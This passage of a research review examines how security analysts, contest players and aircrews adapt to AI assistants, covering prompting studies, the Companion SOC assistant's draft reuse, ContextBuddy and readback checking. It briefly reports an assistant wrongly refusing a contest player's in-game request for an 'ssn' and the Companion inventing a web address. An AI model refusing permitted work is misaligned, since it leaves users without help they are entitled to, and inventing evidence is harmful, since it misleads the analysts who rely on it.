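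Thirteen analysts used the model for only a month or two, and nine of them showed no sign of frustration. One analyst stopped after two wrong answers in a row, and another stopped as soon as the model refused a request. Two others ran into apparent errors and kept using it for months. Singh and colleagues did not interview the analysts or measure how accurate the answers were, so nobody can tell which analysts judged the model correctly.

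The missing accuracy data also limit another of their conclusions, that the model supported many kinds of task without elaborate prompting. Analysts evidently found short, plain questions useful enough to keep asking them, but these records would not distinguish a short question that produced a convincing wrong answer from one that produced a correct answer.

### Phrasing under time pressure

Success is easier to measure in a capture-the-flag security contest, where players attack deliberately vulnerable programs or analyse files to find a hidden string of text, the flag. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave participants in a 24-hour university contest an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude models. They collected 2,299 messages from 38 people, mostly undergraduates, working on 17 new challenges.

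Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error. In practice they delegated most often, typically by pasting in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Delegation had a prevalence of 38%, compared with an average of 16% for refining an answer together, asking for confirmation and rejecting suggestions.

Participants who had solved more security challenges with AI before the contest succeeded in 62% of their tasks, against 27% for the less experienced. They also used recognised prompting techniques more often, 66% of the time against 23%. Their most common technique was to divide a challenge into several logical steps and work through them with the assistant.

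Wording caused some failures. Novices' chats contained 91% of the cases in which the assistant's safety restrictions hindered the user. One participant asked for a target's "ssn" (social security number) and was refused, although the target was part of the game.

Context seems to have mattered more on the hard challenges. Tang and colleagues asked the challenge author to review six chat logs from intermediate and high-scoring teams. One high-scoring team told the assistant that the server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, and included intermediate results in later requests. A lower-scoring team pasted in commands and output with much less explanation. Players with little security knowledge often gave too little context at the start and then spent a long time on an approach that could not work.

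The fourth skill was the weakest. Some of the lowest-scoring teams sent the same challenge repeatedly in the same chat, hoping for a better answer. Tang and colleagues call this "answer shopping" and compare it to playing a slot machine. It succeeded only 13% of the time, about half the usual rate for novices. Under the Roth–Erev rule, the habit could persist because occasional successes strengthen it and failures don't weaken it. More experienced players had a related problem. They too usually ran the assistant's commands immediately and pasted back the output, with a median gap of 23 seconds. Participants rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands.

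One player came second among those with no experience by asking the assistant for explanations and using them to set it new tasks. The player said afterwards that the hardest part was not knowing what to ask, which reflects a gap in security knowledge as much as in prompting. The scores also suggest that both matter, since the highest scorers had expertise in both security and AI. Still, 64% of those with little security knowledge but plenty of AI experience reached intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those with neither solved at most one challenge.

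These comparisons don't prove that better phrasing caused the higher scores. Participants reported their own expertise, and those with more AI experience may have differed in other ways, such as persistence. Only one researcher classified the messages, but got fairly consistent results on a second pass.

### Does anyone's phrasing improve over time?

Neither study shows an individual's phrasing changing over time. Singh and colleagues report that use grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the first months to more than 30 in early 2024, and that most later queries came from returning analysts. But they report each analyst's phrasing only for the whole period, so an analyst who moved from "is this bad?" to detailed requests would look the same as one who mixed the two throughout. Their records link each query to an anonymous analyst, so they could probably show whether phrasing changed. CSIRO,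 the Australian research agency behind the study, has announced a follow-up with two years of data on how analysts' use changes, along with evidence about their experiences.

Tang and colleagues write that teams delegated larger pieces of work as the contest went on. But their main results compare what participants expected beforehand with totals for the whole contest, which don't show change over time. Even a clear trend would not show that people learned to phrase requests differently, because they can hand over more work without changing their wording.

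Their comparison by experience also can't show whether practice improves prompting. People who have solved many challenges with AI may have learned to prompt by doing so, or they may have been good at it from the start and kept going because it worked. Only a study that follows the same people over time can distinguish these explanations.

The evidence on prompt training is just as indirect. Every participant in the contest watched the same two-minute video about the assistant, so there was no untrained group. Liu and colleagues' restatements did teach people about phrasing, but the test covered only one spreadsheet system and did not show whether users remembered the lesson weeks later. Such gains may not last. Tang and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues on beginners in programming, in which hints from a language model helped students fix errors immediately but gave no advantage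 after the hints stopped.

A convincing test in a security operations center would train some analysts and not others, then give both groups new alerts several weeks later. It would need to score the analysts' decisions, because longer or more polished requests are not necessarily better. Some alerts should depend on a fact that only the analyst knows, to show whether trained analysts supply more of the needed context as well as wording their requests better.

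### Do better models make the skill unnecessary?

The best measurement of how people adapt to a better model comes from image generation. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to write prompts that would make an image model reproduce a target picture, with at least ten attempts each. They randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 secretly rewrote the prompts. Participants did not know which model they had, but those with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than those with DALL-E 2, and the gap grew over successive attempts.

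The researchers later ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. The table shows how much closer the images came to the target, on a standard similarity score, than those DALL-E 2 made from its own users' prompts.

| Prompts written for | Run on | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (not statistically significant) |

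About half the gain therefore came from the better model itself, and the other half came from people writing different prompts for it. The total gain was modest, at about 0.19 standard deviations. The better model helped weaker performers more than strong ones, which narrowed the gap between them.

Those results count against the idea that people can ignore phrasing when a model improves, at least for that upgrade. But Jahani and colleagues' own theory leaves room for the opposite result later on. They describe the quality of the output as

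Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

where θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort spent on the prompt. If each unit of effort costs k, and θs is greater than k, the best amount of effort is

x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

and the resulting quality is 1 − k/(θs). Jahani and colleagues state that x* rises with the model's capacity. In fact it rises only while θs is less than e times k, where e is about 2.718. At that point quality is about 63%, and beyond it the best effort falls. With s = 1 and k = 0.1, for example, raising θ from 0.2 to 0.25 increases x* from 3.47 to 3.67, but raising it to 1 reduces x* to 2.30. A moderately better model can thus reward more careful prompts, while a much better one makes most of that care unnecessary.

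Each person in the experiment used only one model, for a single session, so no one went through an upgrade or had to unlearn old habits.

Secretly rewriting users' prompts with GPT-4 removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3, because GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or changed the meaning. A newer model would probably rewrite prompts better. But the users could not see the new wording, so they could not correct it or learn from it, as users could with Liu and colleagues' restatements.

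The security contest provides stronger evidence for automation. Tang and colleagues also ran agents that chose their own prompts and commands, using the same Claude models as the participants. The best agent scored 4,900 points in about four hours of running time, enough for second place among the human teams. It had up to three attempts at each challenge and could run commands directly, so better prompting explains only part of its success. Still, the result shows that a capable agent can do much of the work of wording requests and dividing up a task by itself.

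The contest organisers supplied the files and descriptions for each challenge, but in their daily work analysts usually get alerts without the local facts that explain them. Suppose two companies see the same encoded command under the same account name. In one, it is part of the nightly backup, and in the other, an attacker typed it. A model that receives only the command has no basis for telling the two cases apart. If they are equally common, it will be right half the time on average, however intelligent it is. If 95% are harmless, it can be right 95% of the time by always answering "harmless", but it will miss every attack.

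An assistant with access to the backup schedule could look up the answer, so the analyst would not have to supply it. Better tools reduce how much context users need to provide, as well as how carefully they need to word requests. But tools cannot retrieve information that nobody recorded, such as a colleague's remark that morning about testing a new backup script, or information the assistant lacks permission to see.

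The agent's failures in the contest were partly of this kind. Its developers went back to the five challenges it had not solved and let people step in. The agent then solved two more, which brought enough points for first place. In one of those two, it had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen on a system without one. A person with experience of such programs told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested reading more of the code.

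## How analysts change the assistant

In the security contest, a person got the agent past a firewall by giving it the blocked file. Help like this solves only the immediate problem. An analyst who has to tell the assistant every night that the payroll backup starts at 01:00 would do better to record the fact where the assistant will find it. Where the analyst records it affects how long it lasts and whether colleagues benefit.

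### Where a correction can go

| Route | Who makes the change | How long it lasts | Do colleagues inherit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The analyst, by replying | Until the session ends | No |
| Stored memory | The software, from what analysts say or record | Until someone deletes or replaces it | Only if the team shares the memory |
| System prompt | An analyst or a developer | Until someone edits it | Only if they use the same prompt |
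| Retrieved documents | Whoever adds files or examples | Until someone removes them | Yes, if the team shares the collection |
| Learning from recorded behaviour | Developers, using records of analysts' work | Until the next round of training | Yes, blended with everyone else's habits |
| Retraining the language model | Developers or the vendor | Until the next version | Yes, everyone who uses that version |
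| Redesign | Developers | Until the next redesign | Yes |

To use retrieved documents, the software searches a collection for passages that resemble the request and adds them to the model's input. Learning from recorded behaviour means training a program to imitate what analysts did, such as which log they opened first, so nobody has to write the habit down as a rule.

Analysts can change the assistant most quickly through their replies and personal system prompts, both of which they control. Retraining and redesign affect every user, but analysts have to persuade someone else to do the work.

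Corrections that persist can also keep causing problems. If the backup moves to 02:00 but a shared prompt still gives the old time, the prompt will mislead the assistant on every related alert until someone notices. Retraining an assistant on answers that analysts approved can make it too agreeable.

### The Companion and its drafts

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes how analysts changed an assistant during live work. Two doctoral students joined the SOC of a large university, worked regular shifts for about 14 months, and built an assistant, the Companion, around the routine they had learned. When given a ticket, it searched the logs, looked up outside addresses in reputation services, traced the device and its owner, and drafted a report in the SOC's usual format. It could not close tickets or change the systems it searched. It ran on small language models inside the university, so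 private data stayed there.

The students first used the Companion themselves, then offered it to experienced colleagues for the last four months. Nobody had to use it. The researchers analysed 108 tickets that six analysts had put through it between late April and the end of July 2026. Three of the six handled 100 of those tickets.

To estimate how much of the Companion's writing the analysts kept, the researchers calculated "draft reuse", a similarity score between its draft and the final report that ignores formatting, capital letters and word order. Reports that analysts copied almost word for word had a median score of 99.6%. Reports they wrote from scratch still had a median of 51.3%, because the draft and the report described the same incident and shared details such as addresses, computer names and the name of the detection rule. A score of 50% therefore suggests that the analyst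 discarded the draft.

The score also barely reflects cuts. It uses a formula called the token set ratio, which gives 100% whenever every distinct word in one text also appears in the other. An analyst can delete the last paragraph, file the rest, and still get a score of 100%.

Median reuse across all 108 tickets was 96.7%. The researchers conclude that analysts seldom edited drafts and usually either kept nearly all of one or started again. But when they read the reports, they found more editing than the reuse figure suggests. Analysts filed 35 drafts essentially unchanged, replaced 10, and kept some of the text in the other 63 while changing or dropping the rest. In 20 of those 63, the main edit was to remove the recommended action, and median reuse was still 97.9%.

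### Screenshots as evidence

At first the Companion described its lookups in words. Analysts were reluctant to file these descriptions even when they were correct, and one repeated every search by hand. Their own reports always included screenshots from the tools. On 28 May the researchers added a feature that opens the corresponding web page for each lookup and saves a screenshot of it.

In the four weeks before the change, analysts put only three tickets through the Companion, with a median reuse of 50.0%. Median reuse for the 105 later tickets was 96.7%. The researchers acknowledge that three tickets are too few for a real comparison. The growth in use is better evidence, since the Companion's share of the SOC's tickets rose from 1.4% in its first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four measured. Analysts kept at least some of its screenshots in 95 of the 105 later reports.

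The researchers credit verifiability, meaning how easily an operator can confirm an output without redoing the work. The Companion's text-only model could invent a sentence about a lookup, but it could not produce an image of the page. This explanation is plausible, but analysts also needed the screenshots for their reports, so they may have used the Companion more because its drafts were now complete. Testing a version that gave links to the same pages, without images, would help separate the two explanations.

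A screenshot also can't show that the Companion searched in the right place. One analyst pointed out that a search of Microsoft Defender, a security product, had found nothing because it covered only one type of log. Analysts added their own images to 51 of the 108 reports.

Even so, this episode meets the two-part test for co-adaptation more clearly than the CyberAlly exercise did. Analysts rejected evidence in words, the researchers changed the Companion in response, and the analysts then changed how they worked. Near the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The analysts' feedback led to changes unusually quickly because the developers worked in the same SOC. Analysts who want a change from an outside vendor may wait much longer.

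### What analysts deleted

Analysts kept the Companion's text more often than they accepted its verdict or recommendation. They kept all or part of the text on 98 tickets, agreed with the verdict on 72 and kept the recommendation on 74. On the other 34, they deleted the proposed action and recommended none.

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Recommended action deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 0 |
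| Uncertain | 40 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 10 |

The Companion also called alerts uncertain more often than the analysts did. Of the 40 alerts it called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless and deleted its stated doubts from the report. They left 12 as uncertain and reclassified two as malicious.

Analysts' verdicts differed from the Companion's on 36 tickets, and on 34 of these the analysts chose the less serious verdict. On seven, the Companion had drafted "malicious" and the analyst filed "harmless". The researchers consider only one of the seven a clear mistake by the Companion, which described a piece of malware as though it were on the university's computer when the alert had mentioned it only as background. Most of the others depended on how to weigh the outside address's clean reputation against a suspicious pattern in the traffic. In four cases, the firewall had already blocked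 that traffic.

The researchers take the edits as a sign that analysts did not trust the Companion blindly. On one ticket, an analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from, and it turned out the Companion had invented it. But a changed verdict shows only that the analyst disagreed with the Companion. No one independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study cannot show how often the analysts were right to choose the milder verdict. If one of the 26 alerts was a real attack, the filed report no longer contains the Companion's doubts about it.

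### A local fact the Companion lacked

Of those 26 alerts, 15 came from the same detection rule, which flags connections to Cloudflare tunnels. These tunnels make a program on someone's own computer reachable from the internet. The free version creates an address from four ordinary words joined by hyphens. Attackers use the tunnels to control computers they have broken into, and the alert includes the name of one group that does this. Students also use them to show a project to a friend.

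The Companion had the connection details and the warning, but not the fact that tunnels are common at a university where students run their own devices. The analysts knew tunnels were common there and closed the alerts as harmless. The researchers thought the Companion had reasoned properly and lacked only this background knowledge.

An analyst could tell the Companion in a reply that students often run tunnels on their own laptops, but would have to repeat this for the next alert. A line in the system prompt would also apply to later alerts, but if it said "Tunnel alerts are harmless here", it would still apply on the day an attacker used a tunnel. A better line would be "Students often run tunnels on their own laptops, so find out whose device it is and flag any tunnel from a university server", which gives the Companion the same fact and tells it what to check.

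The Companion might instead learn from old reports, but the analysts had deleted its doubts from them. It would find 15 tunnel alerts closed as harmless, possibly with no reason given. It could then conclude that a tunnel alert on a server is harmless too, although the analysts' reasoning would not hold there.

### System prompts instead of conversation

Analysts could message the Companion at any time after it started work, but they did so on only 17 of the 108 tickets, most often to ask for raw evidence or a different format. They discarded the draft's text on 4 of those 17 tickets, compared with 6 of the other 91. People are more likely to step in when a draft is already poor, so this difference doesn't mean the messages made the drafts worse.

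Analysts more often changed the system prompt, which described which tools to try and in what order, when to abandon a line of inquiry, and how to lay out the report. Some analysts looked up every outside address first, while others started by identifying the device. With help from the researchers, analysts wrote their own prompts, saved them under different names and chose one for each investigation. In the earlier study of 3,090 queries, analysts repeatedly asked for shorter or better text, a preference they can state once in a system prompt.

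On 17 July the researchers added a revised default prompt based on what analysts had told them. It changed only the layout of the report. The original default remained available.

| System prompt | Tickets | Median reuse | Mean reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% | 76.1% |
| Researchers' revised default | 15 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Written by the analyst | 55 | 98.2% | 91.1% |

### Does shaping the assistant increase trust?

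From these results and the growth in use, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* concludes that analysts become more comfortable trusting the Companion's output the more they shape its behaviour. That may be true, but the revised default suggests that layout is a simpler explanation. It changed only the layout, yet it closed 86% of the gap in reuse between the original default and the analysts' own prompts, by both median and mean. If the Companion writes a report the way an analyst likes to file it, its text will match the filed report more closely even if the analyst trusts its findings no more than before.

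The three groups of tickets also differed in other ways. Analysts chose which alerts to give the Companion and which prompt to use. An analyst who already liked the Companion had more reason to write a prompt and was probably more willing to file its drafts. Since three people handled nearly all the tickets, one enthusiast could have had a large effect on the result. Analysts might also have reserved their personal prompts for familiar alerts, whose tickets are easier to draft. And because the Companion kept changing, tickets from before the screenshots and before the revised layout are hard to compare with later ones.

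Analysts may have filed drafts simply to save time. The three main users all said the Companion saved them time, and the researchers estimate a saving of 30–50% per ticket. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes and estimated that they took about 15 by hand. Another took 9.9 minutes with the Companion and estimated 10 to 20 by hand. The third took 20.6 minutes and estimated 8 by hand for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones. The analysts estimated the manual times from memory, and the Companion times include interruptions, so the true saving could be larger or smaller.

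Draft reuse is a poor measure of trust. Median reuse was 94.2% when analysts deleted the recommended action and 97.2% when they kept it, so an analyst can reject the Companion's advice and still have a high reuse score. Reuse doesn't measure accuracy either, because a wrong report filed unchanged scores as high as a correct one.

A stronger test would assign prompts to tickets at random and have other analysts reinvestigate a sample of those tickets without seeing the drafts. The researchers could then compare how often analysts accepted correct and incorrect verdicts under each prompt. If writing a prompt made analysts accept more of both, it would have increased their trust without helping them judge when the Companion was right.

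### Passing examples to colleagues

A personal prompt helps only those who use it, and most analysts at the university SOC were students who stayed for one or two years. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool intended to pass on what individual analysts know. Two doctoral students spent six months with the security staff of a multinational company, where they worked with 18 people and built three tools, including one that wrote searches for the company's log system.

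The log system's vendor had released a similar tool, but the tool had no access to some of the company's important logs, so it could help only with searches like those in the vendor's online documentation. The researchers' first version had much the same problem. They had given it examples from the vendor's website and just one of their own, about repeated failed logins, and its searches were worse when they did not draw on that one. It also couldn't take in an alert's details, so it filled in generic or invented values.

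The researchers then added a separate box for pasting in logs and asked analysts for examples from their own work. Busy analysts were slow to provide them until the SOC's director told them to. For each request, the tool retrieved the three most similar documents from the shared collection and gave them to the model. Analysts used the tool more often after these changes. One said the growing collection of examples helped the whole team because members could learn from each other.

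Colleagues can inherit this work, unlike personal prompts, but mistakes can spread the same way. If a stored search leaves out an important log, the tool may repeat the omission for a colleague who doesn't know where it came from. Someone would need to review the examples and remove old ones, which would add work for people who are already busy.

The company's rules limited what redesign could achieve. Another tool was meant to query internal systems itself to find computers that had stopped reporting to the vendor's security system. The researchers did not get approval for those queries, so analysts had to supply the data by hand.

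Hahn and colleagues base their findings on observation and interviews. Analysts said that the tools saved time, and some were still using them after the researchers left. The study shows why people adopted the tools, but it did not test the accuracy of the searches or of the analysts' decisions.

### Learning from experts' corrections

Analysts in both field studies changed the assistant to get through their work. In reciprocal human-machine learning, the purpose of the system is for people and the machine to correct each other. *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Zagalsky, Te'Eni and colleagues, 2021) describes Fusion, a system the researchers built in which experts and a text classifier learn together to sort messages. The classifier improved as the experts corrected it. *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (2023) describes how the researchers developed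 Fusion on forums about drug trafficking and hacking, then ran two experiments that tracked both human and machine learning over eight rounds.

Cohen, Te'eni and colleagues (2025) applied the method in the hacker-forum study mentioned earlier, *Human–AI Enhancement of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, where two experts sorted 6,651 messages to distinguish professional hackers from amateurs. The experts also drew concept maps, diagrams of the ideas they used and the connections between them. The maps improved along with the accuracy of detection, and the experts came to describe professional hackers by their capabilities, intentions and behaviour.

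People who read thousands of hackers' messages will probably learn something even without the machine's feedback, so better maps alone do not show that the feedback taught the experts. What the classifier learned is also easier to pass on than what the experts learned, because anyone who uses the classifier benefits from its training, while a new colleague would have to study the maps. Zagalsky and colleagues identify recording this jointly gained knowledge as an unsolved problem.

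An astronomy project, Gravity Spy, did compare people with and without the machine's help. *The future of hepatology*, an article about liver disease that uses the project as a model for medicine, describes how volunteers sort bursts of noise in data from gravitational-wave detectors. A program gives beginners clear examples and experienced volunteers ambiguous ones. Volunteers who received this support were 95% accurate and classified 228 items, while the control group was 60% accurate and classified 121. Volunteers also corrected the program and found unfamiliar kinds of noise, which its developers added to the training data. Sorting noise is simpler than investigating an attack, but this comparison is better evidence that the machine helped people learn.

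### Learning from recorded investigations

Reciprocal learning requires experts to spend time giving feedback. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid this by learning from records of past investigations. It learns which information analysts requested for each kind of alert, such as packet counts or the contents of the traffic. For a new alert, it suggests what to look at and leaves the verdict to the analyst.

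The researchers had no suitable records from real analysts, so they simulated analysts with programs that learned by trial and error from numerical rewards. A correct and confident answer earned a bonus of up to 10 points. Each request for a new type of information earned 0.2 points, with a 0.02-point penalty. The simulated analysts therefore gained points by looking at more information, whereas a real analyst loses time with every lookup.

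ContextBuddy learned through a contest between two programs. One produced sequences of requests, the other tried to distinguish them from the simulated analysts' recorded requests, and the first improved by making that harder. When the simulated analysts worked with the finished system, their F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, rose by 2.5% on one set of network data and 9% on another.

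The researchers then tested ContextBuddy with 13 people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before. Each participant classified four alerts under each of three conditions.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Trust in the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the information | 65.4% | 187 | 5.23 |
| Only what ContextBuddy selected | 86.5% | 142 | 4.95 |
| ContextBuddy's selection, with the option to see the rest | 65.4% | 183 | 4.94 |

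With ContextBuddy's selection, participants made 45 correct decisions out of 52, compared with 34 when they saw everything. The gain disappeared when they could switch between the two views. Participants said the views sometimes seemed to support different answers, and they did not know which to believe. They always did the switching condition last, so tiredness may also have contributed. Experienced analysts might make better use of the extra information.

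Participants became more accurate but did not report more trust. Their average trust rating was slightly lower, although the difference may be due to chance. This is another reason to measure trust and accuracy separately when judging a system like the Companion.

ContextBuddy had learned from the simulated analysts and stayed fixed throughout the test, so the human participants did not change it. The experiment shows that a machine's selection can help beginners, but not that the two sides adapted to each other. Singh and colleagues expect to retrain ContextBuddy periodically in real use, which would let it learn from the analysts it assists. But by then those analysts would be looking mainly at what it had suggested. If it never suggested a useful log, that log would seldom appear in the next set of records, and the retrained system would have little chance to learn that the log was useful.

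## Volunteering information and using fixed phrases in teams

An analyst can ask for a log that ContextBuddy never suggests, but only if they already suspect it matters. Teamwork researchers distinguish between pushing information (sending it before anyone asks) and pulling it (asking for it).

A team whose members have to ask for every fact is slow, because each fact takes two messages. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, found that crews using text chat took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a message. At that rate, a question and its answer would wait a total of about 21 seconds to be read, and a fact sent unprompted would wait about half as long. Teams with shorter delays also performed better.

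The more serious problem is that people can't ask about a fact they don't know exists. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which each member of a group knows a fact the others don't, and the group must combine all these facts to find the right answer. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which groups spent much more time on facts several members knew than on facts only one member knew. These groups also reached the right answer less often than groups whose members all knew every fact.

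*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) cites a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks on which groups of leading language models, like groups of people, failed to combine what each member knew. So even a fluent assistant may not volunteer a fact the analyst lacks.

Volunteered information also takes teammates time to read. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025), an AI agent told its human teammates the goals it had inferred for them. They viewed the collaboration more favorably but did not perform better, possibly because the extra information overloaded them during a fast task.

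### An AI pilot in a crew of three

Cooke and colleagues studied pushing and pulling information with a simulated uncrewed aircraft that photographed targets on the ground. The navigator planned the route and told the pilot about speed and altitude limits. The photographer agreed on a speed and altitude with the pilot, took the picture and told the others whether it was good. All three communicated only by text chat. If the photographer needed the aircraft above 3,000 feet and the pilot didn't find out in time, the crew could miss the picture.

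Thirty teams flew five 40-minute missions, with ten teams of each type:

- In the AI-pilot teams, two people worked with a program built on ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and skill.
- In the novice-pilot teams, all three members were volunteers new to the task.
- In the expert-pilot teams, one of the researchers flew the aircraft and followed a script for sending and requesting information at the right moments.

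The AI pilot had a vocabulary of 58,000 words and could cope with some misspellings, but it was not a language model and misunderstood much of what people might type. The researchers therefore gave its teammates sample messages to follow. The navigator was to put everything about the next waypoint into one message, and to say so if there was no altitude limit. The researchers also warned against "A>3000", because "A" could mean altitude or airspeed.

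| Average result | AI pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Questions about others' status, fifth mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |

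The AI-pilot teams sent fewer updates and asked fewer questions than the other teams, so the main difference is that they said less. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the AI-pilot teams pulled information more than they pushed it, but the counts don't quite show that. They base the conclusion on these teams' repeated requests and on their questions not declining over time. Questions did become rarer in the other teams, which the researchers take as a sign that teammates were learning to send what others needed. But the AI-pilot teams asked so few questions at the start that there was little room for a decline.

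The teams with an expert pilot volunteered the most information and also asked the most questions, so asking is evidently not a fault in itself. A well-timed question gets the missing fact and may also show a teammate what to send next time. These were the only teams whose overall scores improved with practice, but the expert also flew better than the other pilots, and that must account for some of their lead.

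Teams with an AI pilot and teams with a novice pilot did not differ significantly in score. But the AI flew worse than the novices, and its teams took longer on each target. Their scores also dropped from the first mission to the last. In four missions the AI pilot stopped responding to its teammates, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores.

Teams also faced surprises, such as a new target mid-mission. The odds of handling one successfully were about four times as high for expert-pilot teams as for novice-pilot teams, and about seven times as high as for AI-pilot teams. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that draws on aviation research, attributes such difficulties to AI teammates' failure to anticipate what others need.

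### Whether people changed to match the AI

The AI pilot's teammates wrote in a form that suited it, but they had instructions to do so before the first mission, so this is little evidence of what people would have picked up by themselves. Their questions stayed rare throughout, and they may have adopted the habits of a quiet partner. But the counts cover the whole team, so a quiet pilot would lower them even if its two teammates wrote as they would have to anyone else. Cooke and colleagues report no change in the AI's own language, so the experiment does not demonstrate co-adaptation.

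An earlier experiment by the same group tested the effect of merely believing that a teammate is a computer. Twenty teams worked with a human pilot in another room, and the researchers told half of them that the pilot was a computer. Those teams made 696 suggestions, against 511 in the others, and nearly all came from the navigator and the photographer. Cooke and colleagues attribute the higher number to a desire to control the machine. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and 90% of the people who were told the pilot was a computer said afterwards that they had suspected a person. The question itself may have suggested this to them.

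*Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, by Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, provides better evidence. Two participants flew missions with an "AI" that a researcher was secretly playing. When conditions deteriorated, the two people volunteered more information to each other, but they and the supposed AI volunteered less to each other. Trust also rose between the two people and fell between them and the supposed AI. If analysts behave the same way, they will tell an assistant less during a serious attack, when it most needs local facts.

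### Newer experiments

Two recent studies reached different results on whether people communicate more or less with an AI teammate. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or a language model agent that could write text, choose images and send messages. People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages, and more of these were suggestions, instructions and plans. They edited the text much less and produced 50% more advertisements per person. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), as the task became harder, communication rose slightly in all-human teams but fell in teams with an AI.

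The tasks probably explain the difference. People had to message the advertising agent to get it to do the work, whereas in a control task talking competes with the work. The advertising agent could also see the whole shared workspace, so its partner had few facts to pass on, but an assistant in a SOC often lacks local facts that its analysts know. Both studies measured how much people communicated rather than whether a needed fact arrived before anyone asked for it, so the question Cooke and colleagues raised remains open for language models.

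### Fixing the words in advance

Air traffic control doesn't leave each pair to work out its own language. Controllers and pilots learn standard phraseology, a prescribed set of words for routine instructions, and use it with people they have never met. They check important instructions by readback:

1. The controller addresses an aircraft by its call sign and tells it to climb to flight level 250, which is roughly 25,000 feet.
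2. The pilot repeats the instruction and the call sign.
3. The controller compares the readback with the instruction.
4. If the pilot said 350, the controller corrects the number and listens again.

AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* explains that the controller is mainly responsible for catching a wrong readback. A pilot who answers only "roger" gives the controller nothing to compare with the instruction. If the instruction itself was wrong, a perfect readback will still match it, although hearing it repeated gives the controller a second chance to notice the mistake.

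Familiar wording makes the comparison easier, but it also leads people to hear what they expect. The Volpe Center's *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* warns both controllers and pilots about this. Standard messages can also be mistaken for one another. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the 2024 runway collision at Haneda airport in Tokyo partly to such a mistake, in which information about the order of departure was taken as permission to enter the runway.

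### How often readback fails

Pilots rarely read instructions back incorrectly, but controllers miss a good share of these errors. Cardosi (1994), in *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, examined 8,444 messages from ten American control towers. Pilots read back 19 incorrectly, and controllers missed seven of the errors, or 37%. That is about one missed error in 1,200 messages. With only 19 errors, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%. An earlier study of approach control, which Cardosi cites, found that controllers corrected only half. Neither figure includes pilots who misheard an instruction and answered only "roger".

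Long messages lead to more readback errors. In Cardosi's earlier study of aircraft en route, messages with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the errors.

Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, scored readbacks much more strictly, using 51 hours of en route recordings from 2006. About 67% of pilots' responses left something out, and another 4% contained an error. Many omissions were probably harmless, but the controller could not check what the pilot left out. Controllers also depart from the standard. Flight Safety Foundation (1997) describes an analysis of three approach control facilities in which 40% of the controllers' 2,500 units of speech contained an error, often a missing key word.

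Even a prescribed language drifts. Pilots in the 2006 recordings sometimes shortened the frequency "one one niner point zero" to "nineteen zip", which a foreign crew listening in might not understand. Prinzo and colleagues could identify this deviation because a manual existed, but there is no such standard for the private shorthand between one analyst and one assistant.

Software could help check readbacks. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,000 pairs of instructions and readbacks, 70% of which contained errors. With only basic instructions, six models judged 71–79% of the pairs correctly, hardly better than the 70% they would have scored by calling every readback wrong. Extra training on similar examples raised three small models to 93–95%. Missing conditions remained a weak point, as when the instruction was to climb "before ALPHA" and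 the readback mentioned only the climb. Most of the models tested were small or inexpensive, and stronger models may do better.

Because real errors are so rare, false alarms would matter more than this test suggests. Pilots answered most of the messages in Cardosi's sample with a full or partial readback. Even if they had read back only half, a checker that wrongly flagged 5% of correct readbacks would raise about 210 false alarms to find at most 19 errors, and controllers would soon stop listening to it.

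An assistant in a SOC receives typed text, so the risk is that it misinterprets a request, rather than mishearing it as someone might over a radio. If an analyst types "close it out" and the assistant replies "closing it out", the analyst can't tell how the assistant interpreted the request. A useful readback names the action: "I will mark alert 4417 harmless and leave the server connected." The spreadsheet system that translated its own code back into English worked on the same principle.

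### One handover, two ways

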